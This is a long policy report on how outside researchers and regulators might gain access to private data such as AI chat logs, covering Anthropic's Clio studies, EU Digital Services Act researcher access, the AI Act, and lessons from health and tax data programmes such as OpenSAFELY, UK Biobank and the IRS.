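The Stanford group found that in over half of the conversations, people delegated consequential tasks, meaning work that affects others or is hard to undo. Earlier research had suggested that people mostly did such work themselves. Anthropic says its partners pursued research it would not have thought to design.

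Some of the other results are harder to trust. Several questions that had worked on WildChat produced misleading categories on Claude conversations, because WildChat contains more casual and creative use. Nobody could read the Claude conversations to correct the categories. Anthropic also warns that Clio's published accuracy rates apply only to the topics of conversations, and that researchers shouldn't cite them for judgements about users' emotions or Claude's behaviour. The Oxford study relies on both kinds of judgement. Its early finding that users are more positive when Claude is warm may be right, but the same model judged both sides of each conversation, which could have created part of the link.

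Anthropic had the privacy of its results tested, but hired nobody to check whether its sample was fair. Researchers at Imperial College London spent two weeks trying to identify users from the published descriptions, and failed. They linked one description to a popular open-source project, because the description repeated distinctive phrases from the software. In response, Anthropic plans to raise its minimum group size substantially. That should protect users better, but it will also hide more of the unusual behaviour researchers might want to study.

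The pilot gave outsiders much more freedom than they have with a finished report. But Anthropic chose partners it already knew, paid for the analysis, ran it on its own servers and made the final decision about what to share. It also found the work slow and expensive, and is still deciding how far to expand the programme.

### Finding rare harms

Statistics are least useful for detecting rare harms. Differential privacy is designed to hide single cases, and Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that Clio can't identify a single case of extreme misuse because it looks for patterns across many conversations.

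But a harm can be rare as a percentage and still affect many people. In June 2025, ChatGPT users sent about 2.6 billion messages a day. If one message in 100,000 led to a dangerous answer, that would be about 26,000 dangerous answers a day. A sample of 1.1 million messages would contain about 11 of them, and a minimum group size of 100 users would hide them.

In this case, the small sample is a bigger problem than the noise. If the company searched a full day's messages and found 26,000 dangerous answers, it could add the noise from the worked example and still publish an accurate total.

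The classifier would cause more trouble. If it caught every dangerous answer but also flagged one harmless answer in 1,000, it would flag about 2.6 million harmless answers a day, roughly 100 for every dangerous one. To correct the total, somebody would have to read a random sample of the flagged conversations. Anthropic warns that Clio's descriptions also tend to overstate safety problems, partly because it told the model to describe harmful behaviour clearly, and it strongly advises against using them to measure how common a harm is.

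Anthropic's safety staff can already trace Clio's results to individual accounts. When they use Clio to look for misuse, they switch off the minimum group sizes and the final privacy check. A few authorised employees may then read the flagged conversations. Staff found a network of automated accounts this way, which was using Claude to produce spam for search engines. The company therefore knows much more about misuse than outsiders can learn from its published statistics.

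An outside auditor could read a random selection of those flagged conversations in a review sandbox, and the company could publish the corrected total with noise added. This would expose a few hundred conversations to one or two people instead of millions to a whole legal team. This method would still depend on the company's classifier to find the harm, so the auditor should also read some conversations the classifier did not flag.

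## What European law lets researchers and regulators see

The outside groups that studied Claude's usage data needed Anthropic's permission. Article 40 of the Digital Services Act, a 2022 European Union law on online platforms and search engines, gives researchers a way to get data from very large online services without the company's permission. The European Commission, the EU's executive, designates services as very large if they reach at least 45 million people a month in the EU. It designated ChatGPT in August 2026.

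### Who can apply, and for what

Article 40(4) covers data that aren't public. To see them, a person must become a "vetted researcher" for a single project. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2050* (2025), usually called the delegated act, sets out the procedure. Applicants must belong to a research organisation, declare that they are independent of commercial interests in the project, disclose their funding and promise to publish the results free of charge. They must also explain why they need each kind of data and how they will keep it secure.

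Applicants don't have to be based in the EU, as Katrin Weller of GESIS, a German social science institute, said in a keynote summarised in *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act* (Bruns, 2026). But applicants do need a data management plan, an assessment of the privacy risks, and security that meets international standards. To compare several platforms, they have to apply separately for each.

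The research must also concern a "systemic risk" in the EU. According to guidance from the European Commission (2025), a project has to help detect, identify or understand such risks, or assess what a platform is doing about them. The risks include illegal content and harm to elections, fundamental rights, children or mental health. A study of whether a chatbot misleads voters should qualify. A general survey of what people use chatbots for, like OpenAI's study of ChatGPT, would need a much clearer link to one of these risks.

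Each EU country has a regulator called a Digital Services Coordinator. Researchers may apply to the one in their own country, but the coordinator in the country where the platform has its EU base decides. The deciding coordinator is usually Ireland's media regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, which was responsible for 15 of the 25 services designated at the time, according to its *Researcher survey report* (2025). If the coordinator approves an application, it sends the platform a "reasoned request" for the data, which the platform has to obey.

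### One application, from the portal to the refusal

Researchers submitted the first applications on 28 October 2025, when the Commission opened an online portal. In one, two computer scientists and a legal scholar at two Dutch universities requested data from TikTok. Goanta and Iamnitchi (2026) describe what happened to that application in *If at first you don't succeed*.

The team was studying how paid influencers and live streams had apparently helped promote candidates in Romania's 2024 presidential election. The Commission was already investigating TikTok over risks to elections, so the link to a systemic risk looked strong. The researchers asked for public posts that they couldn't retrieve reliably through TikTok's own research tool, and for non-public data, including posts that users had reported and TikTok's internal guidelines for enforcing its rules.

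The applicants filed through the Dutch coordinator and expected Dutch administrative law to apply, but the Dutch assessment was only an opinion. The Irish regulator decided the case under Irish law. On 19 February 2026, after about 80 working days, it refused the application on five of seven conditions.

The first failure was a formality. The researchers worked full time at universities, but had sent proof of this in a language that the Irish regulator doesn't officially use. The other failures were more substantial. The regulator wanted more evidence of the researchers' independence and data security, better reasons for the data and time periods they had chosen, and a clearer account of what they could publish without exposing anyone.

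Goanta and Iamnitchi mostly blame themselves. They prepared the application like a bid for a research grant, and now think a university's lawyers, data protection officer and security staff need to be involved from the beginning. They also applied before the Irish regulator had published its guidance. Their advice is sensible, but it favours large universities over small non-profit groups that lack such staff.

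A refused applicant has 14 days to request a review, according to the Law Reform Commission's revised text of the *Broadcasting Act 2009*. An approved one may still have a long wait, because the platform can contest the request. The Digital Services Act and the delegated act set these limits:

| Step | Time allowed |
|---|---|
| Coordinator decides on the application | 80 working days, or longer with reasons |
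| Platform asks for changes to the request | 15 days |
| Coordinator decides on the changes | 15 days |
| Platform asks for mediation | 5 working days |
| The two sides choose a mediator and begin | 20 working days |
| Mediation | 40 working days |

If every step took the full time allowed, without extensions, the researchers would wait about 33 weeks. The coordinator can shorten this by declining to mediate. If mediation fails, the coordinator's decision stands.

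A platform can also go to court. *Article 40(4) of the Digital Services Act*, the law firm Matheson's account of the Irish procedure, advises that a platform may need to do this quickly if it believes a researcher isn't entitled to any access. The Irish regulator can also end access it has already granted if the researcher no longer meets the conditions.

### What platforms can object to

A platform may ask for changes to a data request on two grounds. One is that it doesn't have access to the data, perhaps because they are encrypted or don't exist. The other is that giving access would create a significant weakness in its security or in the protection of confidential information, especially trade secrets.

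The delegated act limits the second objection. Commercial considerations can justify more restrictive access, but not an automatic refusal. A company worried about its ranking system might persuade the coordinator to put the data in a secure environment, but it shouldn't be able to withhold the data just because they are valuable.

The delegated act also addresses a common objection about data protection by treating a reasoned request as a legal obligation under the GDPR, the EU's privacy law. This gives the platform a lawful basis for sharing the personal data named in the request. Researchers need their own legal basis for using the data.

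While the Commission was drafting the rules, platforms argued that their data were too sensitive to share with researchers, who might handle them carelessly. Bruns notes that the same platforms regularly sell data. Those sales weaken the claim that outsiders can't be trusted, but the privacy concern may still be valid because internal records can be much more revealing than the data a platform sells.

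The Commission has already rejected one use of the privacy argument. X, formerly Twitter, cited data protection when it refused to give public data to researchers outside the EU. Tech Policy Press' *What the X Fine Reveals About Data Access* reports that the Commission found that Article 40(12), the separate rule for public data, doesn't restrict where researchers are based. The decision also covered the cost of access and X's refusal to give access to researchers without an institution. The case shows that the Commission will enforce Article 40, though it didn't concern private records.

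### The rules for secure access

The coordinator decides how researchers will see the data. It can have the platform send them a copy or require a secure environment, run by the platform or a third party. The operator of a secure environment must give each researcher a separate login, keep a record of who opened what, and supply enough computing power for the project. The delegated act does not prescribe how to mask personal details, so the coordinator must decide case by case.

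Some of these rules would have helped the newspapers in New York, which had trouble with software and poorly described data. A platform can't restrict standard analytical software or set deadlines for deleting the data unless the coordinator included those limits in the request. The platform must also provide codebooks, records of changes and other documents that researchers need to understand the data.

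Each platform must publish a catalogue of its data to help researchers decide what to request. The catalogue need not be complete, and researchers may ask for data it doesn't list. This right is important because the catalogues have so far been superficial, according to Weller.

The delegated act has no test for whether a platform has handed over all the data requested. The access records track what the researchers did, while the platform only has to notify the coordinator that it has provided the data. Experience with public data suggests that this is a weakness. *Platforms' Research API Data Access* (2026) reviews studies of Article 40(12) and concludes that the data researchers receive differ from what ordinary users see. Researchers can notice that difference by opening the app, but only because the posts are public.

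### Forty-nine applications and no data

By 19 May 2026 the coordinators had received 49 applications, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). Most were for social media data, and AI features were among the main subjects. On 20 May a Commission official said no researcher had obtained access but regulators were getting closer, as Brandstätter (2026) reported in *First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review*. In mid-September, Weller said the coordinators still hadn't approved any applications.

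One of the first requests was about AI. AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit based in Germany, wanted to know how often people visit websites after a Google search, and how often they just read the AI Overview, Google's automatic summary at the top of the results. It suspects the summaries are taking readers away from news sites. AlgorithmWatch sent the request to the German coordinator in the first week of the new rules, according to its *Are Google AI Overviews killing media pluralism?* Google has records that could show this, but without access to them, outsiders can only estimate the effect from falling traffic.

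AlgorithmWatch had asked for data about chatbots once before, on 17 February 2024, the day Article 40 was supposed to take effect. It wanted the data ahead of that year's European Parliament elections, but the delegated act came into force 20 months later, after the vote.

The long checks are somewhat reasonable. Goanta and Iamnitchi accept that researchers asking for some of the most sensitive data on European society should meet a high standard. They also warn that poor applications slow everyone down, since most of the work falls on one national regulator. But the system has not yet given anyone data, so its ability to protect users during research is untested.

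### Does Article 40 cover chatbots?

On 31 August 2026 the European Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine. It appears to be the only standalone chatbot designated so far. According to the Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*, OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply with the extra duties, so researchers can't yet rely on them.

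The designation clearly covers ChatGPT's search function, which had 159.1 million users in the EU. The ordinary chat function is a harder case because it often answers without searching the web. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) note in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* that the decision does not appear to separate the two. The Commission designated Snapchat for its social network but not its private messages, which suggests that it could treat ChatGPT's chat function separately too. But OpenAI has to assess risks from "related systems" as well as from search, and Vermeulen and Lemoine think the chat function may be one of them.

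This difference could affect which usage logs researchers can obtain. If a tenant asks about an eviction and ChatGPT looks up the law online, a researcher has a good argument for requesting the record. If ChatGPT instead answers from what it learned in training, OpenAI could argue that Article 40 doesn't cover the conversation. Many of the most worrying conversations, such as those with people in a mental health crisis, may not involve a search.

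The delegated act lists examples of data that researchers might request, including records of what individual users saw and did on a service. The list doesn't mention chatbot conversations, but it is open-ended. The easiest requests to justify will probably be about search, such as which news sites ChatGPT cites and how often users click on the links. A coordinator could approve such a study without releasing the text of any conversation.

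Under Article 40(12), researchers may also request any data that is publicly accessible on ChatGPT's interface, without being vetted. Most chatbot conversations are private, so this access is of little use here, though it is valuable on a social network full of public posts.

Vermeulen and Lemoine say AlgorithmWatch was already using vetted access to investigate Google, but AlgorithmWatch itself described only a request, and Weller's later account indicates that the request had not succeeded. Researchers interested in ChatGPT can therefore expect a slow start. OpenAI's EU company is in Ireland, so the same busy regulator will probably handle their applications. If someone applied in early January 2027 and OpenAI contested the request at every stage, the data might not arrive until about September.

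### The AI Act

The AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, has separate rules for general-purpose models such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. Article 53 requires developers to publish a summary of the content they used for training. The Commission issued a template for the summary in July 2025.

The template requires developers to name the large public datasets they used and list the web domains that supplied the most text and other material. For large companies, that means the top 10% of the domains they crawled. Developers must also state whether they used licensed material, data from their own users or text generated by other models, and describe how they handled copyright opt-outs and illegal content.

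A newspaper could learn from the list that a company had collected a lot of material from the newspaper's website, but not which articles were in the corpus or whether the company had obtained more copies elsewhere. A novelist might recognise the name of a dataset known to contain pirated books, but would still have to establish that their novel was in the version the company used. The summary doesn't let anybody search the corpus, and its detail is limited partly to protect trade secrets. Developers have until August 2027 to publish summaries for models they released before August 2025.

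The Commission has stronger powers. Under Article 91, it can demand the technical documents that a developer must keep and any other information it needs to check compliance. Article 92 lets it evaluate the model if that information isn't enough, or to investigate a systemic risk, which in this law means large-scale harm from the most capable models. For an evaluation, the Commission may appoint independent experts and demand access to the model, including its source code, through an interface or other technical means.

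The Act set 2 August 2026 as the start date for these enforcement powers. A developer that breaks the rules or refuses access can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

Neither article mentions usage logs. The Commission could probably use Article 91 to demand some of them, for example to check how a developer had handled a serious incident like the attack on Hugging Face. Academics can't invoke Article 91, because only the Commission has that power. An expert appointed under Article 92 would test the model but have no general right to read what people had asked it.

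The EU's code of practice, which developers can follow to show that they comply, also calls for giving outside evaluators "appropriate" access. Charnock and colleagues point out that the code doesn't explain what this means in practice. They would reserve their highest level of access, the only one that lets evaluators query the training data, for cases such as a big jump in a model's abilities.

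### Subpoenas in the United States

American regulators can demand internal records without an AI-specific law. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI in 2026. CBS News reported in October that the FTC wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. According to Axios, the agency also demanded testimony from Anthropic executives later that month.

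An FTC subpoena can demand more from a company than an Article 40 request can. The agency doesn't have to show that it is studying one of a fixed list of risks, and it can ask for emails and internal reports as well as data. It could also ask for usage logs if they were relevant to a possible violation. If the company objects, the FTC needs a court to enforce the demand.

The FTC generally has to keep documents it obtains confidential during an investigation, and if it closes the case without action, the public may never find out what they contained. Vetted researchers in Europe, by contrast, have to publish their results. Outside the courts, researchers in the United States still depend mostly on a company's invitation for access.

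## Health records: research inside secure environments

Health services have let outside researchers study patients' records for decades, and those records are as private as most of what people tell a chatbot. Some services published records with the names removed, and others sent copies to approved researchers. More recently, several have moved the work into secure research environments, partly because of problems with the copies.

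### Australia's published medical bills

In August 2016, Australia's health department published the medical and pharmacy bills from 1984 to 2014 of about 2.9 million people, a 10% sample of Australians. The department had encrypted the ID numbers of patients and doctors, removed some rare events, and shifted every date at random by up to two weeks. Anyone could download the file without registering.

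Culnane, Rubinstein and Teague describe in *Health Data in an Open World* (2017) how they undid much of this protection. They guessed the encryption method from the department's description of it and recovered the doctors' ID numbers in September 2016. The department then took the file down. Giving each doctor a randomly chosen number would have avoided this problem, but the patients were identifiable even without decryption.

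Teague first searched for herself. The data included 17,310 women born in the same year as her. Only 59 of them had given birth in the same two years as she had, and 23 of those lived in her state. None matched her children's exact birthdays, so she wasn't in the sample. If she had been, the facts on a typical Wikipedia page would have been enough to find her medical history.

More than 55,000 women in the data had a pattern of childbirth dates that matched nobody else born in the same year. Increasing the random shifts in the dates to up to 28 days would still have left 30,000 women unique. Shifts of up to 90 days would have left more than 9,000 unique and made the dates too inaccurate for many studies of pregnancy.

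Culnane and colleagues also looked for politicians, athletes and other people whose births, injuries or operations had been in the news. Of 43 searches, seven found exactly one matching record, and they think three or four of those records belonged to the right person. That is about the expected number, since a 10% sample should contain around four of 43 people. Another promising match, for a senator who had been treated for tuberculosis, turned out to be someone else's record.

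A company with its own records could identify many more patients than a researcher relying on newspaper stories. In 2014, nearly 900,000 of the 2.1 million patients with bills had a unique total of government payments for medical services. A health insurer could therefore have recognised many former customers from these totals alone, then read decades of their medical history.

The government then tried to make re-identifying its published data a crime, but the bill failed. The law would mainly have deterred researchers who report such weaknesses, since an insurer that quietly matched its customers to the records would have had no reason to tell anyone. *Stop the Open Data Bus, We Want to Get Off* (2019) reports that Australia's privacy regulator concluded the patients were not "reasonably identifiable". In that paper, the same team re-identified people in a second dataset, published by the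 state of Victoria.

### How OpenSAFELY works

OpenSAFELY, a platform for research on English patients' records, takes the opposite approach. Researchers at Oxford built it early in the COVID-19 pandemic, when the health service needed answers within weeks. It runs inside the data centres of TPP and Optum, the two companies whose software stores most GP (family doctor) records in England, and can analyse the records of more than 58 million patients, according to OpenSAFELY.

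Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a new inhaler keeps people with asthma out of hospital:

1. The researcher applies to NHS England, the public body that controls the data and decides which projects to approve.
2. The researcher writes a program that picks out patients by the standard codes for asthma and for the inhaler, and tests it on dummy data (invented patients).
3. The platform runs the program on the real records, inside the data centre.
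4. The researcher examines the resulting tables and charts in a secure area, without ever seeing a patient's record.
5. Trained checkers review whatever the researcher wants to take out. As NHS England's *OpenSAFELY COVID-19 and Data Analytics services* puts it, "only anonymous aggregated data" can leave.

OpenMined's procedure for company data is similar, but OpenSAFELY also asks researchers to share their code and maintains live public lists of approved projects, jobs running on the platform and published research. If a researcher ran fifty analyses and published only the most exciting one, others could find out. A program written to look up a neighbour would also leave a public trace.

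By June 2023, the project numbers on OpenSAFELY's list of approved projects had reached 155, and 97 projects were under way. Until recently, the law limited the platform to research related to COVID-19. In January 2026, the team reported that over 80% of GP practices had agreed to activate a wider service (OpenSAFELY meeting notes, 2026). The following month, NHS England invited applications on other health questions, at £25,000 per project (Bennett Institute, *OpenSAFELY news you can apply to do non-COVID research from today*, 2026). A University of Nottingham study of a test for bowel cancer was one of the first of these projects to win support from an NHS England advisory group (NHS England, *PAG minutes 11 August 2026*, 2026).

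The protection limits what researchers can study. Clifton Rise Family Practice tells its patients in *The NHS OpenSAFELY Data Analytics Service* that researchers can use codes for diagnoses, prescriptions and test results but not written notes, letters or images. If a GP writes that mould in a child's bedroom seems to be causing the child's asthma, researchers can see the asthma diagnosis but not the GP's comment about mould. They also can't open a strange-looking record to check whether someone mistyped a date.

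The platform also leaves out patients whose practices use other companies' software, and newer projects exclude anyone who has told their GP not to share their records for research. These gaps could distort a result if the missing patients differ from the rest, but NHS England publishes these exclusion rules, so researchers know which groups are missing.

### How a table can expose a patient

One thing output checkers look for is the subtraction problem that also affects company usage statistics. Suppose a researcher counts the patients of two GP surgeries who went into hospital with pneumonia last year. Only one of the Southside surgery's patients was aged 40 to 64, so the researcher hides that number:

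| Age | Northside | Southside | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 40 | 23 | 18 | 41 |
| 40 to 64 | 31 | hidden | 32 |
| 65 and over | 12 | 14 | 26 |
| All ages | 66 | 33 | 99 |

Hiding the count of one patient achieves nothing, because anyone can work it out by subtracting 31 from 32. A neighbour may well know who the patient is, since a week in hospital is hard to keep secret. If a second table shows how many people in each group had HIV, the neighbour can subtract again and learn whether this patient did.

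UK Biobank (2026), a charity that holds health data on 500,000 British volunteers, tells its researchers to round such counts to a multiple of at least five and to calculate totals from the rounded numbers. Rounded to the nearest five, the row for ages 40 to 64 becomes 30, 0 and 30. The zero could mean none, one or two patients. The top row becomes 25, 20 and 45, so its total is four too high, which would rarely change a study's conclusions.

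A checker can easily spot this problem in one table, but it is harder when two researchers request separate tables months apart, one for Northside and one for both surgeries together. The checker then has to know which tables have already left the secure environment, or apply the rounding to every table.

A trained AI model is much harder to check than a table of results. UK Biobank's Oversight Committee warns that a model trained on participants' records might reproduce them if someone prompts it in the right way. Nobody can tell whether a model contains a patient's records by reading its billions of internal numbers, so a checker would have to test the model or keep it inside the secure environment.

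### Why UK Biobank sent out copies

UK Biobank had sensible rules for published tables, but until 2026 it had no system for checking the files that researchers took away.

UK Biobank's volunteers joined between 2006 and 2010, gave blood samples, answered questions about their lives, and agreed that researchers around the world could use their data for health research. When UK Biobank opened the data to researchers in 2012, it let them download de-identified copies. It says this was then the only feasible way to share data on that scale. Researchers' institutions signed a contract promising to keep the data secure, share them with nobody, and delete them when a project ended, usually after three years.

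UK Biobank described these arrangements using the Five Safes, but it relied on the contract to provide the "safe setting". The charity could vet researchers and remove names from the data, but it could not see what happened to a file on a computer in another country.

The charity later built an online platform, mainly because of the size of the data. The participants' complete genomes would take up petabytes, and storing a copy would have cost each research group millions of pounds a year. The platform opened to all researchers in 2021, but they could still download most other kinds of data until 2024. By then, more than 4,000 projects had received copies.

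UK Biobank is still trying to get those copies deleted. About 700 institutions whose contracts have ended have not confirmed that they deleted theirs. Many may have deleted them without completing the paperwork, but the charity doesn't know which. The contract allows UK Biobank to audit these institutions, and the Oversight Committee now wants it to do so where the risk is greatest.

The copies also spread by accident. Journals encourage researchers to publish their code, and during 2025 a growing number of researchers uploaded participants' data along with it, often to the code-sharing site GitHub. UK Biobank now scans for such data every day, but removing a file doesn't help if somebody has already copied it. UK Biobank has also suspended a major American university over one researcher's carelessness.

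### Records for sale

On 14 April 2026, an anonymous researcher told UK Biobank that someone was offering participants' data for sale on Xianyu, a Chinese second-hand marketplace owned by Alibaba. It found more than 160 listings that mentioned UK Biobank. Most offered either help with analysis or statistics that were already public, but three appeared to offer individual participants' data, and one of these was advertised as covering all 500,000 participants.

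The Oversight Committee's report traces the data to research projects at Chinese hospitals. In two of the three cases, the hospital said someone outside the approved project had used a registered colleague's login. One was a postgraduate researcher and the other a temporary employee. The source of the third dataset is less clear because a screenshot in the listing came from one hospital's project, while a dataset from the seller was one supplied to another hospital's project.

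The committee believes that in all three cases people altered the data and then exported them from the platform. UK Biobank had blocked downloads of its original files in 2024, but researchers still needed to export their results, and nobody checked whether a file labelled as results was really a table of patients.

UK Biobank already knew about this weakness. In 2025 it had agreed with NHS England and the government that GP records would stay off the platform until it could check outputs. It was developing an automatic system because nearly 5,000 people used the platform each month, and checking their results by hand would take about 80 full-time staff. In the meantime, it could have checked a sample by hand or limited the size of the files people took out.

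A minister told the House of Commons on 23 April that the incident was "an unacceptable abuse" of the charity's data, according to Parallel Parliament's *Thursday 23rd April 2026* (2026). Alibaba removed the listings, and UK Biobank believes nobody bought the data, though the committee says it has had to rely heavily on the hospitals' own accounts. A contractor working for UK Biobank obtained participants' data linked to one listing, so at least one seller could supply data. UK Biobank's own monitoring had missed all the listings.

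UK Biobank also says it knows of no case in which anyone has identified a participant without that participant's help. This is weak evidence of safety, because the Australian study shows how much a few dates can reveal, and someone who identified a participant for a bad purpose would be unlikely to report it. UK Biobank withholds some revealing details, such as rare occupations and which hospital admitted a participant, but researchers still receive diagnoses and other health data. The committee considers the evidence on the risk inadequate and wants outside research that takes the latest AI models into account.

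One expert quoted by the Science Media Centre thought the move to the platform was the most important change because it fixed a weakness "built on trust". The move fixes that weakness only if someone checks the outputs, because these data had left through the platform.

The lack of checks also hurt honest researchers. UK Biobank closed the platform to everyone on 23 April, which stopped analyses halfway through and threatened some students' thesis deadlines. It first expected to reopen the platform in early May. The charity's chief executive then promised a phased return from September, at first without downloads (Collins, 2026, *UKB-RAP*). Manual checks with limited capacity would follow later in the year, and automatic ones by early 2027.

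On 22 October, Collins said that an independent security firm had found the platform secure, but that the platform still needed approval from the government and the bodies that control the health data (Caixin, *闲鱼泄露健康数据事件溯源 英国生物银行将加强审查*, 2026). The University of Manchester invites researchers to discuss the "staged reopening" on 16 December (*UoM UK Biobank Users Dec meeting*, 2026).

### The European Health Data Space

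The European Union's regulation on the European Health Data Space requires secure environments for research on health records. It came into force in March 2025, but most of its rules on research don't apply until March 2029. Each member country must set up a health data access body, which decides who may use health records and for what purpose. Hospitals and other holders must then supply the data, though patients may opt out.

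Researchers will work in what the regulation calls a secure processing environment. They may take out only results that contain no personal data, and the operator must keep a record of who used which data. The regulation forbids researchers to try to identify anyone. It also bans some uses, such as advertising and decisions to refuse someone insurance.

These rules are stricter than the Digital Services Act's, which sometimes let an online platform send researchers a copy of the data they request. They also give the holder less control, since the access body normally provides the environment. A holder that meets certain conditions can run its own environment and assess applications, but the access body still decides on them. Nobody will know until 2029 how well the access bodies can check results from a whole country's researchers.

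### What carries over to AI data

UK Biobank's experience is a strong argument against handing out copies of chat logs or training corpora. A court can order litigants to delete a dataset when a case ends, but like UK Biobank, it would have trouble confirming that every expert and law firm had done so. The sale listings also show that vetting inspectors isn't enough, since at least two of the people who took the data had used somebody else's login and never passed UK Biobank's checks themselves. An AI company that opens its logs should therefore check any data being taken out, even if it trusts every approved inspector.

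OpenSAFELY's public record of jobs works well when the body that holds the data has little to fear from the questions. It would need changes before an auditor could use it to inspect an AI company. The auditor would have to wait until after the inspection to publish the searches, and an independent organisation would have to run the server so that the company couldn't watch the searches as they happened.

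That independence is the main thing AI data lack. NHS England decides who may study English GP records, but GPs wrote those records to treat their patients, and most studies are about diseases and medicines. NHS England isn't completely neutral, since a study might show that it handled an epidemic badly. But an AI company under inspection has a much greater conflict of interest, because it made the product, holds the logs, and decides who may see them.

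Chat logs are also much harder to analyse without reading them. A program can count asthma patients across thousands of practices because GPs use the same set of codes, but no code marks a conversation in which a chatbot gave a tenant bad legal advice. A language model would have to classify the text, with the same risk of mistakes as in the company usage studies. OpenSAFELY also excludes all free text, which makes up most of a chat log.

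Better record-keeping could help with part of this. Noori, Boussina and colleagues (2025), in *A global log for medical AI*, point out that hospitals have no widely adopted standard for recording each use of AI in patients' care. They propose a standard called MedLog, with nine fields that include the model's version, the user, the input, the output and what happened to the patient. A hospital in Bern used it to monitor an AI system that warns of failing circulation or breathing in intensive care. The records showed that 16.5% of the alarms came in the first hour after admission, when doctors were already watching patients closely, so the hospital stopped sending doctors those alarms.

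An outside inspector could have found the same pattern by sending in a program, since each alarm has a time and a patient number. Chatbot companies could record similar details in standard fields, such as the model version, the time, and whether a safety filter blocked the answer. Inspectors could then compare how often filters blocked answers before and after an update without reading any chats. They would still need the text to judge whether the filters had blocked the right answers.

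Health researchers also have a clearer claim to people's data than AI inspectors do. UK Biobank's participants volunteered, and only 158 had confirmed their withdrawal by 22 May 2026, a month after news of the listings broke. English patients can opt out of research and may benefit from what it finds. Chatbot users might welcome an inspection that made the product safer, but few expected a stranger to read their messages.

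A law could create an independent body for AI logs, like Europe's health data access bodies, and require companies to supply the data. Companies would then no longer control their own inspections. But a public body would gain access to millions of private conversations, including some in which people criticise their government or confess to crimes. There would need to be strict limits on what police and other officials could request from the body. It would also be safer for the body to run approved programs on the companies' servers than to collect the conversations itself.

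## Tax records: sworn researchers, synthetic files and checked queries

The United States already has a law that keeps tax records from most officials while letting a few outsiders study them. Under section 6103 of the Internal Revenue Code, *Confidentiality and disclosure of returns and return information*, tax returns "shall be confidential" unless the code itself allows someone to disclose them. Congress set strict conditions on sharing them with other agencies after the Watergate scandal exposed abuses of taxpayers' information (Raymond 2026, *IRS under Trump unlawfully shared taxpayer info with immigration authorities, court rules*).

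A separate section, *Unauthorized disclosure of information*, makes it a crime for current and former federal employees and contractors to reveal a tax return without permission. The maximum sentence is five years in prison. Even looking at a return without permission can bring up to a year in prison, and the taxpayer can sue for damages.

### Joining the tax agency without pay

Outside researchers get around the ban on disclosure by working for the tax agency, the Internal Revenue Service (IRS). The IRS's *2026 Joint Statistical Research Program Call for Proposals* requires each project to have a "tax administration purpose", which is broad enough to include how tax policy affects families and businesses. Applicants have to show that public data can't answer their question, list the data they need and describe the tables they plan to publish. The agency also considers whether it can spare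 the staff.

Researchers who are US citizens and pass a background check can become unpaid IRS employees for up to two years at a time. An IRS employee prepares a data extract for their project, and they may open it only on IRS equipment. Colleagues without access to the records can see early results if the results don't reveal any taxpayer's information.

Before publication, the IRS checks that the paper doesn't expose a taxpayer, go beyond the approved project or reveal confidential IRS processes. It promises not to "censor or veto any research findings". That promise is harder to keep for a paper about tax audits than for one about wages, because the audit paper may have to describe how the IRS chooses whom to audit. Still, researchers have published critical findings, including a 2023 report by a Stanford and Treasury team that the IRS audited Black taxpayers at about three to five times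 the rate of other taxpayers.

The best-known research on confidential tax records is a 2014 study of social mobility by the economist Raj Chetty and colleagues, which linked the records of more than 40 million children and their parents. A child from the poorest fifth of families had a 4.4% chance of reaching the richest fifth if the family lived around Charlotte, North Carolina, but a 12.9% chance around San Jose, California. The researchers could work without names, but a public file that also left out where each family lived and which child belonged to which parents would have been useless to them.

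### The researchers left outside

Few researchers get this kind of access. In *A Feasibility Study of Differentially Private Summary Statistics and Regression Analyses*, Barrientos, Williams and colleagues (2021) complain that clearance can take several months and that the nearest secure research centre may be hundreds of miles away. It was 417 miles away for one of them. They cite a finding that economists with access to confidential data through these centres published 24% more papers in top journals each year. Part of that gap may exist because stronger researchers are more likely to get access.

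The joint research programme also opens irregularly. Before 2026, the IRS had called for proposals only in 2012, 2014, 2016, 2018 and 2023, according to its *2026 Joint Statistical Research Program application window opening soon*. It postponed the 2025 round until it had settled its staffing levels, according to its *2025 Joint Statistical Research Program application window postponed*. People who applied in September 2026 will hear back in January 2027 at the earliest.

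Everyone else had to use the public-use file, a sample of individual returns that the IRS had altered to protect taxpayers. *Improving the Timeliness, Accessibility, and Usefulness of Tax Data* (USAFacts, 2026) reports that even the Congressional Budget Office, which forecasts the effects of tax changes for Congress, depends on it. The newest file covers 2015, so when Congress was deciding in 2025 whether to extend the 2017 tax cuts, the public had no detailed file showing their effects.

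The file also became less useful as the IRS tried to protect taxpayers' privacy. The agency removed all geographic information and merged the highest earners into one record. USAFacts reports that experts no longer consider these steps sufficient, because people can now identify a household from fewer details.

### Invented returns and a server for the real ones

The Urban Institute, a research organisation in Washington, has been working with the IRS on two replacements. One is a synthetic file, which contains only invented returns. The Tax Policy Center, which the Urban Institute runs jointly with the Brookings Institution, says these are drawn from a smoothed version of the pattern in the real returns. An invented return might show $41,300 in wages, two children and a childcare credit. It might resemble thousands of real families' returns, but it isn't a copy of any of them.

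A researcher can test a program on such a file, as with OpenMined's mock data, and can also estimate whether there are enough returns to answer a question. But a link between two columns may be missing or wrong if the people who built the file didn't model it.

The second replacement, a validation server, is meant to solve this by running the researcher's program on the real returns. Mendonca, Miller and colleagues (2024) describe a working version in *Safe Data Technologies Validation Server Prototype*. The researcher writes the program using the synthetic file and submits it, and the server adds noise to the results. Graphs show how much more accurate each result would become if the researcher used more of a limited privacy budget. The researcher has one budget for results examined inside the server while refining the analysis and another for results to publish. Because the server adds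 the noise automatically, IRS staff have less to check by hand.

Strict differential privacy bases the amount of noise on the most that any conceivable person could change a result. For incomes, the noise must be large enough to hide a billionaire, even in a town that has none. The prototype instead uses a method devised by Chetty and his colleague John Friedman, which bases the noise on the most that anyone in the actual data changes the result. This makes the results more accurate, but because the amount of noise depends on the secret records, the method provides only part of the mathematical privacy guarantee.

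Error messages are another problem. If a program fails because no one in a small county claimed a particular credit, a detailed error message discloses that fact, but a vague one leaves the researcher unable to fix the program.

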